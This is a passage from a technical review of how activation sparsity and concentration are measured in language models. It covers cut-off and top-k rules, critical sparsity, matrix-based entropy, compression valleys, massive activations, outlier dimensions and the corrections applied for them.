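| 0.1 | 8% | 0.48N |
| 0.02 | 38% | 0.48N |
| 0.01 | 68% | 0.48N |
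| 0.005 | 95% | 0.48N |

Every row could be the same vector multiplied by a different constant, in which case its apparent sparsity would range from almost none to almost total while its concentration stayed the same.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures*, applied this cut-off to six models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to StableLM with 3.6 billion. For each model they report the highest share of activations below 0.01 in any layer. The scores run from 0.036 for BLOOM to 0.616 for StableLM, and they interpret StableLM's score as a sign of efficient, selective activation that could save up to 60 per cent of computation. But Gaussian vectors with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.011 would produce the same two scores, so the difference could come from scale alone. The models do appear to differ in scale. The mean activation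 in the final layer was −1.84 for BLOOM and 0.005 for StableLM, though means are only a rough guide because positive and negative values cancel. Taking the highest share across layers adds to the problem because it favours the layer with the smallest values.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also use these scores to claim that decoder models, which generate text one token at a time, are sparser than encoders, which read a whole text at once. But only one of the six models, BERT, is an encoder, and its score of 0.039 is slightly higher than that of BLOOM, a decoder. They acknowledge using only two prompts per task for each model. A cut-off proportional to each vector's root mean square would at least have removed the effect of overall scale.

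Even within one model, a small change in the cut-off can have a large effect. *Activation Concentration* (Yang, Anik and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images, video or human motion by removing noise in steps. The models use GELU, and the quality of the generated motion dropped abruptly when the cut-off rose from 0.164 to 0.17. GELU's lowest possible output is about −0.170, which may explain the drop. A cut-off of 0.17 deletes practically every negative value, whereas 0.164 keeps those from inputs between about −0.93 and −0.59.

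### Rules that fix the answer in advance

Other rules adapt the cut-off to the data. The next table shows how many coordinates each of four rules counts as active in the running example, (4, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), in the same vector halved, and in a vector of eight ones.

| Rule | Example | Example halved | Eight ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off: at least 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-k: the 2 largest | 2 | 2 | 2 |
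| Top-p: the fewest that hold 80% of L1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Max-p: at least half the largest | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Top-k always returns the number of neurons that the researcher chose, so the test only measures how well the model works with that many. Mixture-of-experts models fix part of the count in a similar way. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, sends each token to 8 of the 128 small feed-forward networks in a layer, so about 94 per cent of the layer's neurons are inactive before any cut-off applies.

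Percentile rules fix the average number of active neurons instead of the number for each token. In *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models*, Paul, Yi and Yang (2026) describe one such rule, CATS, which sets each layer's cut-off at a chosen percentile of the gate activations in sample text. In their tests, a target of 50 per cent produced an actual sparsity of 43.9 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 45.4 per cent in Qwen3 8B. The shortfall gives some information about how the test text differed from the sample, but the target still mostly determines the measured sparsity.

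Yang and colleagues used 0.164 both as a fixed cut-off and as a target, under which 16.4 per cent of a layer's neurons should exceed the cut-off on at least one token. In two of the motion models, 88 and 94 per cent of neurons exceeded the fixed cut-off on at least one token. The target did not suit such layers, and to reach it the search had to raise the cut-off far above the range of the fixed ones. Yang and colleagues call this "threshold inflation".

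Equal sparsity can also do unequal damage. *ActTail* (2026) argues that a uniform rate across layers costs accuracy at high sparsity because some layers matter more than others. Paul and colleagues therefore limit the damage to each layer's output. If $y$ is the full output of a layer and $\tilde y_t$ is its output after deletion of gate activations below $t$, they choose the largest $t$ for which the average of

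$$\frac{\lVert y - \tilde y_t\rVert_2}{\lVert y\rVert_2}$$

stays within a budget. At 43.9 per cent sparsity in Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an average accuracy of 76.2 per cent, compared with 75.4 for the percentile rule and 77.1 for the intact model. However, they adjusted the budget to reach a target sparsity, so only the distribution across layers was a result.

In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) also let the total number of neurons kept vary. They rank neurons by the length of each one's contribution to the layer's output, which does not change when individual neurons are rescaled. They delete the smallest contributions until every layer has the same relative error, then raise that error until the model's perplexity is 1 per cent higher than before deletion. The measurement is the number of neurons left. In a ReLU model with 800 million parameters, this was 61 per cent lower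 than the number of non-zero neurons. So even in a model whose activations can be exactly zero, most of the non-zero neurons may contribute very little.

### How much can a model lose?

Szatkowski and colleagues also fix the damage and measure the count, using the top-p rule. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one kind of vector in the feed-forward layers, such as the gate.
2. Choose the share $p$ of the $L_1$ norm to keep, apply the rule to every token and layer, and set the remaining coordinates to zero.
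3. Record the average share of coordinates deleted and the model's accuracy on nine tasks.
4. Repeat for other values of $p$. The highest share deleted with at least 99 per cent of the original accuracy is the "critical sparsity".

A model that originally answers 60 per cent of questions correctly must therefore still answer 59.4 per cent correctly. The table gives critical sparsity, in per cent, for models before instruction tuning. "Input" is the vector that enters the feed-forward layer. The last column shows the result of deleting from the input and intermediate vectors at once.

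| Model | Intermediate | Input | Gate | Up-projection | Input and intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 29 | 23 | 33 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59 | 35 | 29 | 40 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69 | 43 | 42 | 42 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 51 | 53 | 42 | 66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 36 | 26 | 37 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 37 | 28 | 31 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47 | 42 | 17 | 29 | 37 |
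| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50 | 40 | 26 | 36 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71 | 39 | 40 | 43 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61 | 48 | 37 | 43 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 54 | 40 | 52 | 59 |

The intermediate vector tolerates the most deletion in every model. This makes sense because it is a product, and a product is small if either factor is small. Of the other vectors, only the gate comes straight out of a nonlinearity that shrinks negative inputs, but surprisingly, it usually tolerates no more deletion than the input or the up-projection. Values that the activation function pushes towards zero therefore cannot be the main reason deletion is harmless.

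Top-k and top-p gave nearly the same accuracy at a given sparsity, as did versions of top-p based on squares or square roots, but max-p did worse in some settings. All these rules delete the smallest coordinates first, so if they delete the same number from one vector, they delete the same ones. They can therefore differ only in how they divide the deletions among tokens and layers.

Results varied much more between tasks. Szatkowski and colleagues found that easier tasks tended to tolerate more deletion, but with many exceptions. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by diffusion, critical sparsity for the intermediate vector was 51 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and 83 per cent on PIQA, which tests physical common sense. Some of this variation may be noise, because a model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly needs only eight more errors to fall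 below the threshold. Deletion also made a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B write longer answers, and its score on one test fell partly because these ran past the length limit.

Instruction tuning raised the intermediate vector's critical sparsity from 74 to 84 per cent in Gemma 3 27B but lowered it from 71 to 60 per cent in Qwen2.5 3B. Training can evidently change a model's tolerance for deletion by ten percentage points or more, even when the architecture stays the same.

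### Model size and training data

Whether larger models are sparser depends on whether one measures the percentage of active neurons or their number. Li and colleagues found that widening T5's feed-forward layers lowered the percentage but raised the number. Cetin and colleagues found that even the number fell, from 39 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 24 in one with 2 billion, when both had the same penalty on activations.

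Luo and colleagues found that model size had almost no effect on the active share. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and similar width-to-depth ratios, and estimated the active share that each would approach with unlimited data. This limit rose slightly with size in ReLU models, from 6.1 to 7.8 per cent, and fell slightly in SiLU models, from 40.9 to 38.2 per cent. For a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters, the estimate was 6.5 per cent.

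The amount of training data had opposite effects on the two kinds of model. With $D$ as the number of training tokens in billions, the fitted curves for the active share are

$$A_{\text{ReLU}} = A_0 + e^{\,b - cD^{\alpha}}, \qquad A_{\text{SiLU}} = A_0 - \frac{c}{D^{\alpha}},$$

where $A_0$ is the limit and each model has its own constants. For the smallest models, going from 10 to 100 billion tokens lowers the ReLU share from 7.9 to 6.7 per cent and raises the SiLU share from 37.5 to 39.8. More training does not make networks sparser in general.

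Critical sparsity tends to grow with size, most clearly in Gemma 3, but in Qwen2.5 the 3B model tolerates more deletion from its intermediate vector than the 7B or 32B models. The two findings are compatible because Luo and colleagues kept a model's proportions constant and extrapolated over data, while the released models that Szatkowski and colleagues tested cover a much wider range of sizes and also differ in shape. Shape alone can matter. In a 0.1-billion-parameter ReLU model, the active share rose as the model became wider and shallower, until it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

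The results for depth are equally mixed. In T5, the first and last few layers were denser than those in between, but in the penalised model that Cetin and colleagues studied, the first two layers were the least active. *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to count the parameters that strongly affect the output, and found many in shallow layers and few in deep ones. This count measures influence instead of activation size, so it need not agree with the other two results.

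### Why tolerance of deletion does not count features

A critical sparsity of 50 per cent does not necessarily mean that half of a layer is idle, because a vector of random numbers can lose half its coordinates almost as easily. In a Gaussian vector with standard deviation 1, the coordinates with magnitudes above $t$ account for a share $e^{-t^2/2}$ of the $L_1$ norm. Keeping 80 per cent of the norm requires $t = 0.67$. About half the coordinates have magnitudes below that, and together they account for only 7 per cent of the energy.

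This result does not depend on the number of features. Suppose that an activation vector $x$ is the sum of $m$ perpendicular features, each with unit length and strength 1, and that its coordinates look Gaussian. If we delete the half of the coordinates that are smallest in magnitude to get $\tilde x$, the readings along the $m$ feature directions add up to $x \cdot \tilde x$. This sum equals the remaining energy, $0.93m$, so the average reading is 0.93 for any $m$.

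Tolerance to deletion shows that the deleted activations contributed little to the tested output, or that others could make up for their loss. Suppose up to six of a layer's ten neurons can be deleted without changing any answer on a test. All ten may carry the same feature, in which case the remaining four are enough. Or each may carry a different feature, with only the four strongest affecting the answers on that test. The critical sparsity is 60 per cent in both cases, but the layer represents one feature in the first case and ten in the second.

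Deleting neurons for one token also doesn't show which neurons the network uses on other tokens, because the rule chooses a new set for each token. In one of the motion models that Yang and colleagues tested, about 85 per cent of individual activations were below the cut-off, but only 12 per cent of neurons stayed below it on all 242 tokens of a sequence. If tokens were independent, practically no neuron would stay below it throughout, since $0.85^{242}$ is about $10^{-17}$. The tokens therefore share many inactive neurons, but the other 88 per cent of neurons in the layer are each active on at least one token.

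## Entropy of whole representations and the effect of outlier dimensions

Counts and deletion tests treat each token separately, so they cannot show whether the tokens of a text have similar activation vectors. Other measures stack the vectors of many tokens into a matrix and estimate how many directions those vectors occupy together. Rotating the axes does not affect these measures, but a single very long vector or very large coordinate can determine the result, and both are common in language models.

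### Entropy of a matrix

Suppose a layer gives each of a prompt's $T$ tokens a vector of $N$ coordinates. Let $X$ be the matrix with these vectors as its rows. The Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every pair of tokens. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ split the total energy of all the vectors among perpendicular directions. Matrix-based entropy is the entropy of their shares:

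$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

The exponential $e^H$ is an effective number of directions. It cannot exceed the number of tokens $T$ or the number of coordinates $N$, so a 50-token prompt has at most 50 effective directions, even in a layer with 4,096 coordinates. Comparing prompts of different lengths therefore requires dividing $H$ by its maximum.

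An example with two tokens of two coordinates each shows how this differs from the entropy of one vector. For the tokens (4, 3) and (3, 4), the Gram matrix has 25 on the diagonal and 24 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 49 and 1, so their shares of the total are 0.98 and 0.02, and the effective number is 1.10. The last column of the table gives the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

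| Two tokens | Effective number of each vector | Effective number of the matrix | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (4, 3) and (3, 4) | 1.92 | 1.10 | 0.04 |
| (5, 0) and (0, 50) | 1 | 1.06 | 1 |
| (5, 0) and (−5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows show that the two entropies can move in opposite directions. In the first row, each vector is as concentrated as possible, but the two are perpendicular, so together they cover both dimensions of the plane. In the second, each vector spreads its energy over both coordinates, but the two point in almost the same direction. The third row shows that the relative lengths of the token vectors also matter.

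The term "effective rank" is used for different quantities. Jin and colleagues use it for a single vector. Roy and Vetterli, who introduced it, applied it to a matrix and calculated the shares from the singular values of $X$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $K$. Singular values of 3 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.75 by their definition, while the corresponding eigenvalues, 9 and 1, give $e^H = 1.38$. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that the effective rank is below $e^H$, but this example shows that the inequality runs the other way. The proof assumes that the shares from the eigenvalues are the squares of the shares from the singular values, but both sets of shares can add up to 1 only if there is a single direction.

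### Dispersion

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, use a simpler measure. They take one vector $e_i$ from each of $n$ text segments, by default from the last layer, and average the cosine distance over all pairs:

$$\overline{D} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}\right).$$

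Dispersion depends on the signs of the vectors but not on their lengths. Two opposite vectors are the largest possible distance apart, but they lie on one line, so the matrix has an effective number of 1.

They sorted 100,000 segments of 512 tokens by perplexity and measured the dispersion within each bin. Segments that the model predicted better had more dispersed vectors, in models from the Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen families. In Llama 3.2 1B, the relationship was unclear in the early layers and grew stronger with depth. A bin's dispersion also depends on how varied its texts are, so the correlation alone doesn't show that spreading vectors apart helps prediction. Two further results make that more plausible. During training, the vectors moved apart even within groups of 100 contexts that all continued with the same ten words. Adding a term to the training loss that pushes vectors apart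 also lowered perplexity.

### The fall in entropy at mid-depth

Skean and colleagues computed matrix-based entropy at every layer in two ways. For prompt entropy, the rows of the matrix are the token vectors of one prompt. For dataset entropy, each row is the average of a different prompt's token vectors.

In Pythia-410M, a language model that predicts text from left to right, prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was deeper in larger models, and it grew during training while the first layers barely changed. BERT, which reads text in both directions, kept high entropy throughout. In Mamba, which replaces attention with a recurrent mechanism, entropy varied less across layers than in Pythia. Among five image models, only AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, had a similar dip, so Skean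 and colleagues attribute the dip to training on next-item prediction. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports a dip in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, where entropy starts high, drops and rises again, with peaks near layers 27 and 28.

The dip attracted attention because the middle layers are also useful. On 32 tasks such as classifying, clustering and matching texts, the best middle layer beat the last layer by 2 to 16 percentage points. The gains for three models appear in an earlier paper by the same group, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*

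| Model | Average score, last layer | Average score, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B, a transformer | 64.7% | 66.8% |
| Pythia 410M, a transformer | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| Mamba 130M, recurrent | 46.9% | 50.9% |

Comparing the best of many layers with the last layer alone somewhat favours the best layer. More importantly, Mamba gains as much as Pythia although its entropy hardly dips, so the middle layers can do well without a fall in entropy. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, prompt entropy also correlated less strongly with task performance than three other measures did. One was curvature, which measures how sharply the vectors turn from one token to the next, and the other two measured how well the vectors survive small changes to the text.

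*Does Representation Matter?* also reports a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, in Llama 3 8B, and no correlation in Mamba2 8B. This contrast is weak evidence that compression helps, because Mamba2 scored 26.8 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing, and so had little real performance that could correlate with entropy.

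### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

Much of the dip has a simple explanation that starts with a few very large activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values in the residual stream thousands of times larger than typical. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

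| Model | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | the first, and the first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | the first |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | the first, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. The first token's two massive values, about 2,622 and 1,547, hold practically all its energy, so its effective number of coordinates is about 1.8 out of 4,096.

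Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how a layer produces massive activations. For a few output coordinates, a feed-forward layer's output is approximately $\lambda(s \cdot h)^2$, where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is very large. Tokens whose $h$ aligns with $s$ get a huge output, which the residual stream carries forward until a late layer adds the opposite value. The first token aligns reliably because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. In all seven models they tested, over 98 per cent of vocabulary items produced massive activations in first position. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger for these activations to a single coordinate of that feed-forward layer's input,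 whose index is fixed for each model.

Outlier dimensions, unlike massive activations, are large on most tokens rather than on one or two. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, define them as coordinates whose median magnitude over 50,000 inputs falls in the top 1 per cent of all values in the layer. They found between 4 and 38 in the last layers of eight models, and most were not outliers in earlier layers. Other papers define outlier dimensions by variance, which does not always select the same coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied an older definition to Llama 2 7B and 13B and found 10 and 25 outlier coordinates, none of which had massive activations.

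Either kind can overwhelm a concentration measure. Appending one constant coordinate of 20 to the running example, (4, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), cuts the effective number from 2.72 to 1.33, although nothing else has changed. If the outlier holds a share $s$ of the energy, the entropy of the whole vector is

$$H = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}} ,$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other coordinates. Here $s$ is 0.94, so the pattern of activity in the other eight coordinates counts for only 6 per cent of its original weight. Their length now matters more than their pattern. Doubling all eight while the outlier stays at 20 raises the effective number to 2.01, even though the eight are exactly as concentrated as before. Two inputs can therefore differ in measured concentration only because one has a longer vector outside the outlier.

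### How one token produces a compression valley

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove that the same thing happens to matrices. They also argue that massive activations cause both attention sinks and compression valleys. An attention sink is a token, usually the first one, that draws a large share of attention whatever its meaning. "Compression valley" is Skean and colleagues' earlier term for the dip in entropy at mid-depth.

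Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest eigenvalue of $K$ is the most energy that the tokens have along any single direction, so it is at least their energy along the direction of $x_0$:

$$\lambda_1 \;\ge\; \sum_i \frac{(x_i\cdot x_0)^2}{\lVert x_0\rVert^2} \;=\; M + \alpha R .$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the other tokens' energy that lies along $x_0$. Dividing by the total energy $M+R$ gives a minimum for the largest share, $p = (M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$. Entropy is highest when the remaining energy is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of the matrix. So, as long as $p$ is at least $1/r$,

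$$H \le -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1).$$

If 100 token vectors have equal length and are all perpendicular to one another, their effective number is 100. If the first becomes 100 times as long as the rest, then $p = 0.990$, the bound is 0.10, and the effective number is at most 1.11, even though the other 99 have not changed. A valley of this kind can therefore occur whether or not the layer has discarded information about the text.

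The measurements match the derivation closely. In Pythia-410M, the bound nearly equalled the actual entropy in the middle layers, where $\alpha R$ was small compared with $M$. Across six models and 7,500 mathematics problems, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. Entropy recovers near the end as the other tokens' vectors grow, until the first token's vector is less than ten times as long as theirs, compared with over 1,000 times in the middle layers.

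To test whether massive activations cause the drop in entropy, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token at the layers where these activations arise. In Llama 3 8B, entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. They give these values in bits but also call the measure normalised entropy, which would make the values fractions of the maximum. For a prompt of 200 tokens, 0.5 bits would mean about 1.4 effective directions, while half the maximum would mean about 14. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B the massive activations build up in stages, and removing only one stage restored part of the entropy.

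An earlier result fits this account well. Skean and colleagues measured entropy within each layer and found the sharp drop only after the steps that add a result back to the residual stream. The normalised vectors that enter attention showed only mild compression. They suggested that the residual stream filters out noise, but normalisation could also explain the difference. It gives every token's vector roughly the same length, so a drop caused by one long vector should disappear. The next layer's input is therefore much less compressed than the residual stream.

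Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also propose a function for the valley. They suggest that models mix information between tokens in early layers, compress it in the middle and refine it at the end. Simple classifiers trained on a layer's vectors did best at 25 to 75 per cent of the model's depth, while next-word prediction kept improving to the last layer. The classifiers did best at the same depth as the compression, but this does not establish that compression improves them, and the ablations measured entropy, attention and vector length, not classification. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations keep a stable direction once they have formed and that this reduces the diversity of representations, but this finding concerns only the few tokens that have them.

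Training experiments suggest that models can do without the massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Training set-up | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
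| The same, with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Standard, without weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |

The three altered architectures kept their attention sinks and predicted text at least as well as the standard one. Massive activations and sinks are therefore separable phenomena, although massive activations can still produce sinks in ordinary models. In the last row, a common training setting changed the largest activation threefold. Raw matrix entropy depends heavily on that number, so comparing it across models can be misleading.

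### A few coordinates decide cosine similarity

Dispersion ignores the length of vectors, so a long first-token vector cannot dominate it, but an outlier dimension can. The running example and a copy with its two halves swapped, (0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 2, 2, 1), are perpendicular, so their cosine distance is 1. Appending a constant 20 to both vectors reduces the distance to 0.06 and the effective number of the matrix they form from 2 to 1.14.

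In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that this happens in real models. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution to the average similarity of random pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, one of 768 coordinates contributed 99.6 per cent. In the last layer of GPT-2, three contributed 97 per cent. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest contribution was about 3 per cent. These few coordinates largely account for the narrow cone that earlier work had concluded transformer vectors crowd into.

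A constant coordinate would raise all similarities without changing which pairs look most alike, so they also tested the differences between pairs. After they removed a single coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained only 4.6 per cent of the variance in the old ones. Differences in cosine similarity between pairs of tokens in that layer therefore depended almost entirely on that one coordinate.

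Outliers also complicate the comparison between middle and last layers. When Timkey and van Schijndel corrected for them, similarities in late layers agreed with human ratings of word similarity about as well as those in middle layers, or better. Several of the tasks that Skean and colleagues used depend on distances between vectors, so outliers could explain part of the last layer's poor performance on those tasks.

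### Artefacts or working parts?

Timkey and van Schijndel regard outlier dimensions as an obstacle to studying representations. They set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. In all the models, the dominant coordinates tended to vary with position and punctuation.

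Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, reached a different conclusion after studying models fine-tuned on five yes-or-no language tasks. They took the coordinate with the highest variance and classified each sentence by whether its value was above or below a threshold. In GPT-2, this gave an average accuracy of 79.7 per cent, compared with 81.9 for the full model. The drop was much larger in BERT, from 83.6 to 69.4 per cent, and in RoBERTa, from 88.2 to 71.2. On one task, however, BERT's fifth-largest outlier was nearly as accurate as the whole network. Fine-tuning trains a model to separate two classes, and giving a coordinate high variance is one way to do that, so the result provides little evidence about what outliers do before fine-tuning. Rudman and colleagues did find that outliers from pre-training usually persisted.

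Macocco and colleagues tested larger models without fine-tuning, by having them predict the next word of 50,000 Wikipedia fragments.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
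| StableLM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, the outliers promote common words. Pythia 12B predicted 11,116 different tokens without the outliers, up from 7,504 with them, and with only the outliers left it predicted mostly "the", "a" and a few others. When a rarer word fits better, the other coordinates outweigh the outliers' effect. In OPT 13B, the outliers' contributions to the output nearly cancel out, which may be why deleting them has so little effect.

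Sun, Chen and colleagues found that a model can depend on activations that carry almost no information about the input. Setting four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero reduced average accuracy on five tests from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent, but setting them to their average values left it at 68.94. These activations are practically constant across texts. In the comparison above, Macocco and colleagues only set outliers to zero, so some of the damage they found may also come from removing a constant.

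The second property matters more for a study of concentration. A value that never changes cannot be used to tell whether one input uses fewer features than another, even if the model would fail badly without it. This is a good reason to leave massive activations out of such a comparison. The case for removing outlier dimensions is weaker, because in some models they vary with the predicted word or the task.

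### What the corrections hide

The usual corrections each deal with some outliers and miss others.

| Correction | One token with massive activations | A coordinate that is large on every token | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the first token | removes it, if no other token has them | no effect | what the model stores at that token |
| Give every token the same length | stops it dominating the matrix | no effect | real differences in length |
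| Subtract each coordinate's mean | little effect | removes the constant part | what all inputs share |
| Standardise each coordinate | only partly effective | removes its dominance | which coordinates vary most |
| Clip large values | reduces it | reduces it | differences above the limit |
| Replace values by ranks | reduces it | reduces it | all differences in size |

Dropping the first token is simple and works for Llama 2 13B. In Llama 2 7B, however, the first full stop or line break can still have a value of about 802. Squared, that one value contributes more energy than 600 ordinary tokens would if each had 4,096 coordinates of 0.5. Anyone using this correction should therefore also check other positions for long vectors.

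Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, gave the best agreement with human similarity ratings and improved agreement in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting only the mean was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outliers also vary a great deal. But standardising gives a coordinate that carries mostly noise the same weight as one that separates the inputs well. It also works poorly when there are massive activations. If a coordinate is 2,622 on one token in 4,096 and close to zero on the rest, its standard deviation is about 41. After standardising, that token is still 64 standard deviations from the mean, while the coordinate's ordinary variation on the other tokens shrinks to almost nothing. Removing tokens with massive activations before computing the means and standard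 deviations avoids this.

A related method subtracts the mean and deletes the directions with the most variance. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the results were sensitive to how many directions they deleted, and that no number helped much in GPT-2's last layer. This method is particularly unsuitable before computing matrix-based entropy, because deleting those directions makes the remaining spectrum look more even, whatever caused the imbalance.

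Clipping sets every value above a limit to that limit. In the running example with the extra 20, clipping at 4 gives an effective number of 3.59, and clipping at 2 gives 4.61. Neither recovers the original 2.72, because the outlier still counts as an active coordinate, and clipping at 2 also removes the difference between 4 and 2. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues clipped the massive activations in Pythia-410M. They report in the text that entropy rose as the limit fell, as their theorem would suggest, but the plot's caption describes more compression.

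Ranks work well for comparing vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rank correlation agreed with human ratings better than cosine similarity did in every layer of every model, although standardising often agreed better still. Ranks can't measure how concentrated a single vector is, because any vector of $N$ different values has the ranks 1 to $N$ and would get the same score. The Gini index avoids this problem by using ranks only as weights and keeping the values, but outliers still affect it. Appending the 20 raises it from 0.625 to 0.75.

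Of these changes, only deleting the outlier coordinate returns the example to exactly 2.72. In a real model, deletion requires a rule for what counts as an outlier, and it may remove a coordinate that the model uses to choose its next word. Reporting the measure with and without the outlier coordinates shows how much of a difference between inputs comes from them.

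## Whether harder or unfamiliar inputs give sparser activations

Jin and colleagues report that the last hidden state of a language model becomes more concentrated as a task gets harder, so a concentration measure could be especially useful for detecting when a model is struggling. They equate difficulty with distance from the training data, and so treat hard and unfamiliar inputs as one category. But a competition problem may still be hard for a model that saw it many times in training, and a simple sentence about an invented person is easy even though it is unfamiliar.

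### Four kinds of difficulty

The last hidden state is the last layer's vector at the final token of the prompt. The model uses it to predict the first token of its reply. The table shows how Jin and colleagues varied difficulty.

| Kind of difficulty | Easier inputs | Harder inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | mathematics problems at level 1 | problems at levels 2 to 5 |
| Answer choices | questions with 10 options | the same questions with 15 or 20 |
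| Knowledge conflict | a true passage | the same passage with a term altered |
| Context length | a question with 8,000 tokens of background | the same question with up to 64,000 |

The mathematics problems came from MATH-500, a set of 500 problems graded from basic arithmetic to advanced competition questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, Top-10% Energy rose with each difficulty level and the mean absolute value fell.

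The second comparison used questions in 14 subjects from the MMLU-Pro test and added plausible wrong options, for example by flipping a sign or changing a unit. With these options added, Qwen2.5-3B's activations became sparser on five measures in nearly every subject. Four other models showed the same pattern on average.

The altered passages contradicted what the model had learned in training. One defined a "random variable" as a named container that stores a value in a program, where the original said "variable". In Qwen2.5-3B, the altered passages raised the Hoyer measure by 0.038 and Top-5% Energy by 0.011. Both measures also rose in models with up to about 70 billion parameters.

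In two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.2 1B, longer backgrounds also made the last hidden states more concentrated. The intermediate layers barely changed, and the difference appeared only near the output.

This evidence is fairly broad. Shorter vectors cannot fully explain the result, because Top-k Energy, Hoyer and the effective number do not depend on a vector's length. Agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than agreement between models and tasks, since a single change in a vector, such as one coordinate growing, changes all the measures.

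### Strong for averages, weak for single problems

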